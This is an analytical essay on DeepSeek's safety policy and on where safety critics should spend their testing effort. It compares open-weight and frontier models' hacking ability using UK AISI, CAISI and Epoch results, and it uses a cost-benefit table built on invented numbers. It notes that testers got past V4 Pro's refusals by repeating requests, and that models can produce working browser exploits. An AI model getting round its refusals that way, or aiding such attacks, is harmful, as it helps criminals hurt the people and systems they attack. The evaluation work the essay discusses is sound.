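DeepSeek's insistence that it remains committed to open weights may be a message for Beijing as well as for its users. Webster (2026) noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that observers had predicted since R1 that the Chinese government would eventually push its developers to close their models, yet the open releases kept coming. If DeepSeek expected such a rule, it had good reason to write a milder one itself first. That would explain why it wrote the policy around the release of weights and defended openness at such length. But private advice from officials would explain these choices equally well, and outsiders cannot tell which occurred.

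The effects of rising capability, the agent incidents and TC260's warnings are also hard to separate, because all three came within months of each other and each made the others more persuasive. The direct effect of Western criticism is easier to judge. No part of DeepSeek's policy depends on a jailbreak score from Cisco or CAISI, and DeepSeek named no critics in its published reasons. Western researchers seem to have had more influence on which dangers DeepSeek lists and how it tests for them than on its decision to act.

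How DeepSeek releases its first L3 model will be more informative than any of this. If it sells access but withholds the weights, either safety or revenue could be the reason. If it also delays the paid service until the model passes its tests, revenue would be a much less likely reason.

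## Should safety critics spend effort on developers they can hardly reach?

Safety critics should probably spend effort on developers they can hardly reach if the work is useful to someone else. Once a research group has built a safety test, running it on one more model takes little extra work, and hosts, users and security staff can act on the result even if DeepSeek ignores it. Trying to persuade DeepSeek alone is much harder to justify, because outsiders have so far got it to make only changes that required little sacrifice. Critics have rarely argued this question in print, so readers have to infer their positions from what they test and whom they address.

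### Where critics could put their effort

Some critics hold every developer to the same standard, wherever it is based. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", a rule that applies to Meta as much as to DeepSeek. A critic who reports R1's failure in Cisco's test and leaves out Llama's looks partisan, which gives DeepSeek an easy reason to ignore the finding. A company choosing between the two models also needs both results.

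A common standard already exists in rough form. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies on which dangerous abilities should trigger which safeguards. None of the companies was Chinese. Nine policies set capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for stopping a release.

A critic can now check DeepSeek's December 2026 policy against the same list. The policy includes conditions for withholding weights, a committee and a yearly review. But its levels depend on how a model compares with its rivals, while OpenAI, for example, asks whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A critic who applies one standard to every developer would also have to mention that, by METR's count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds.

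Critics could instead concentrate on developers who listen. No prominent critic of DeepSeek seems to have defended this view at length, though there is decent evidence for it. Companies that agreed to take part in Stanford's 2024 transparency index disclosed more about their models, while DeepSeek has answered neither Stanford nor the Future of Life Institute. American developers have made promises that critics can quote back to them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise may be illegal. These companies also build the most capable models, so a model that escapes its operators' control is most likely to appear there first.

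If critics spent no effort on developers they can hardly reach, a developer could escape scrutiny by not replying to them. Critics would also be assuming that developers don't change, but DeepSeek went from publishing nothing about red lines to publishing a policy within a year.

A third group of critics tests Chinese models and addresses the results to people other than the developers. Li Xiaojian, of the Chinese testing company Fangcun AI, told Global Times that independent assessments also help organisations that deploy AI to understand the risks beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, took this approach in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how well DeepSeek's V4 Pro could hack, then urged defenders to prepare, but made no specific request to DeepSeek.

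Such results can spread quickly. Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro on 26 November 2026, and four days later Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) told French IT managers that the assessment raised questions for companies that self-host such models.

Chinese evaluators are a promising audience because developers already work with them. Concordia had worked with Z.ai in September, before its DeepSeek report, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs its own tests for extreme risks, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes them in English. Its co-author Bowen Zhou also leads TC260's working group on AI safety, so a Western test that his laboratory adopted could reach people who write Chinese standards.

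The drawback is that nobody asks DeepSeek, the one company that can retrain the model or withhold its weights, to do either. Critics also can't choose who uses their results. After Concordia's report, the Israeli news site ynet suggested that more governments might blacklist DeepSeek, which could discourage the next Chinese developer from paying for a test.

### Comparing the options with numbers

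To compare these options, take each audience in turn and multiply the chance that the criticism changes its decision (p) by the harm avoided if it does (h). Add up the results, then subtract the cost of the work and of its side effects:

value = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … − effort − side effects

Each p is the *extra* chance that the criticism creates, so a filter that a bank would have bought anyway adds nothing to it. The harms also should not overlap. If a host already filters a request, DeepSeek prevents less harm by training its model to refuse that request than it would if the host had no filter.

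Suppose a small team can afford one of three projects. It could run the same test on an American model and a DeepSeek model. It could test only the American model and work closely with its developer. Or it could test only DeepSeek's model and write for hosts, businesses and Chinese evaluators. All the numbers here are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary:

| Audience | Harm avoided if it acts | Same test on both models | American model only | DeepSeek's model, for other readers |
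|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | 100 | 6% → 6 | 12% → 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 200 | 1% → 2 | 0 | 1% → 2 |
| Hosts and businesses | 20 | 10% → 2 | 5% → 1 | 30% → 6 |
| Chinese evaluators | 100 | 1% → 1 | 0 | 4% → 4 |
| Effort | | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Side effects | | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Net value** | | **5** | **8** | **5** |

The project that tests only DeepSeek has the largest side effects, because politicians could use results that include no comparison with American models to argue for a race with China.

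Testing only the American model comes out 3 units ahead if the chance of persuading DeepSeek is 1%. At 2.5%, both projects that include DeepSeek gain 3 units and tie with it, and at any higher chance they come out ahead. Nobody can estimate that chance to within 1.5 percentage points, so the ranking is fragile. DeepSeek did respond to outsiders in four known cases, but those concerned privacy, security and disclosure, and are weak evidence of whether it would retrain a model.

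The trade-off is also smaller than the table suggests, because designing a test usually takes far more effort than running it again. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its hacking exercise would cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A team already testing American models could therefore add ten runs with V4 Pro for about $12. Translating the results and following up with hosts would cost much more.

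### How far Chinese open-weight models trail

The harm column depends partly on how capable the Chinese models are. Researchers usually express how far these models trail the frontier as a lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates this lag for general ability, and its *Open-weight models* page also covers hacking. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons were mostly Chinese.

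| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

By UK AISI's figures, the gap in hacking is narrowing, and Epoch AI's later estimate falls at the upper end of UK AISI's range. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks, whereas Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. A lag of four to eight months fairly summarizes the 2026 estimates.

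Measuring the gap in months can understate it. The four-month lag Epoch reported corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on both UK AISI's short hacking tasks and its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier, on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest hacking models even at its release. Critics who test only DeepSeek because it is famous may therefore miss the more dangerous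 model.

UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because they come from fewer tests. The network results don't show whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. UK AISI also warned that Chinese developers might not repeat the jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

### Why a weaker model can matter more

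When an open-weight model runs without a host's filters, its main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse, which does not stop much. V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. For a rough comparison, suppose V4 Pro answers every malicious request, while OpenAI's safeguards block a share *b* of those sent to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 then gives criminals less usable help than V4 Pro if 0.71 × (1 − *b*) is below 0.32, which happens when *b* is above about 55%.

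That calculation treats all challenges as equally harmful, which is its biggest flaw. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new open-weight model well below the latest frontier models at hacking. The hardest tasks showed this most clearly. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 on average. An unguarded model is no danger in an attack it cannot carry out, so for those tasks critics should worry about the American models. (The agencies tested these with their outer safeguards off, although the public versions have them on.)

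The danger therefore depends on which attacks a trailing model can already carry out. CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's report, argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Epoch's work on Firefox shows why. The browser's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 do this, and it produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A model weaker than the world's best is enough for this attack if it finishes before users update.

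Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. He is probably right about hospitals, but better-equipped defenders still benefit, so persuading DeepSeek to withhold a model would prevent less harm overall.

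The lag also limits what American safeguards achieve. If OpenAI keeps criminals away from a new hacking ability and an open-weight model has the same ability six months later, the safeguards have given defenders six extra months. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that the gap between the frontier that companies can control and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he was discussing UK AISI's figures, not his company's.

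In the invented example, the DeepSeek-only project would do equally well if the American developer could prevent only 75 units of harm instead of 100. The case for concentrating on developers who listen is therefore weaker for misuse. It remains strong for loss of control, which can happen without anyone publishing weights. Critics worried about loss of control would do best to work with the laboratories that build the strongest models, while those worried about criminals have much more reason to test DeepSeek.

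### Practices that suit all three views

Critics who disagree about strategy could still adopt the same five practices:

1. run identical tests on Western and Chinese models
2. tell the developer before publishing
3. publish in Chinese
4. make one claim per complaint
5. disclose funding and interests

Cisco, CAISI and UK AISI each ran the same tests on American and Chinese models, and Concordia AI included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Palo Alto Networks tested only DeepSeek's models, so its readers could not tell whether DeepSeek was unusual. Identical conditions are harder to achieve than identical tests. Filters on OpenAI's service may have helped o1-preview in Cisco's test, while the American models in the Kimi K3 test had theirs switched off. Where they have access, testers could avoid this problem by reporting one result for the model without filters and another for the product people use.

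Wiz warned DeepSeek before publishing, and the Future of Life Institute sent it a survey before grading it. Cisco's post doesn't mention any contact with the company. Advance notice can help a developer improve its next model and correct mistakes in the report. Critics should set a deadline so a company that never replies can't delay publication.

Western critics have done worst at publishing in Chinese. They have mostly written in English and left translation to others. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* explains Chinese developments to English readers, but it is hard to name a Western publication that explains Western safety work to Chinese engineers. Critics could start by publishing a summary of their findings in Chinese, with the method and harmless sample prompts.

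A complaint that keeps to one claim is harder to dismiss and easier to act on. UK AISI's post covered only hacking. In May 2026, Pelrine and his colleagues at FAR.AI published a test of V4 Pro that examined only whether its built-in safeguards reliably prevent harmful help. By contrast, NIST's 2025 summary of CAISI's work combined jailbreaks, party narratives and download figures, and Anthropic's post on distillation combined missing safeguards with chip controls. CAISI could have published the same data as separate reports, which would have given DeepSeek one on jailbreaks that did not also accuse it of spreading propaganda.

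Concordia set the best example on disclosure by publishing the terms on which DeepSeek had paid it. Cheng Yuan, who works on safety and governance at Concordia, told the *South China Morning Post* that the independence of outside testers is key to trust in their results, as Metro Libre reported. Fangcun disclosed that DeepSeek had not paid it. Security vendors such as Cisco and Enkrypt AI mostly let readers infer their commercial interest from the product recommendations, and a sentence at the top stating it would have been clearer.

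Of these critics, Concordia comes closest to meeting all five, though it is Chinese and DeepSeek paid it. UK AISI is probably the best Western example for testers to follow, and it could improve by publishing its next comparison in Chinese as well.
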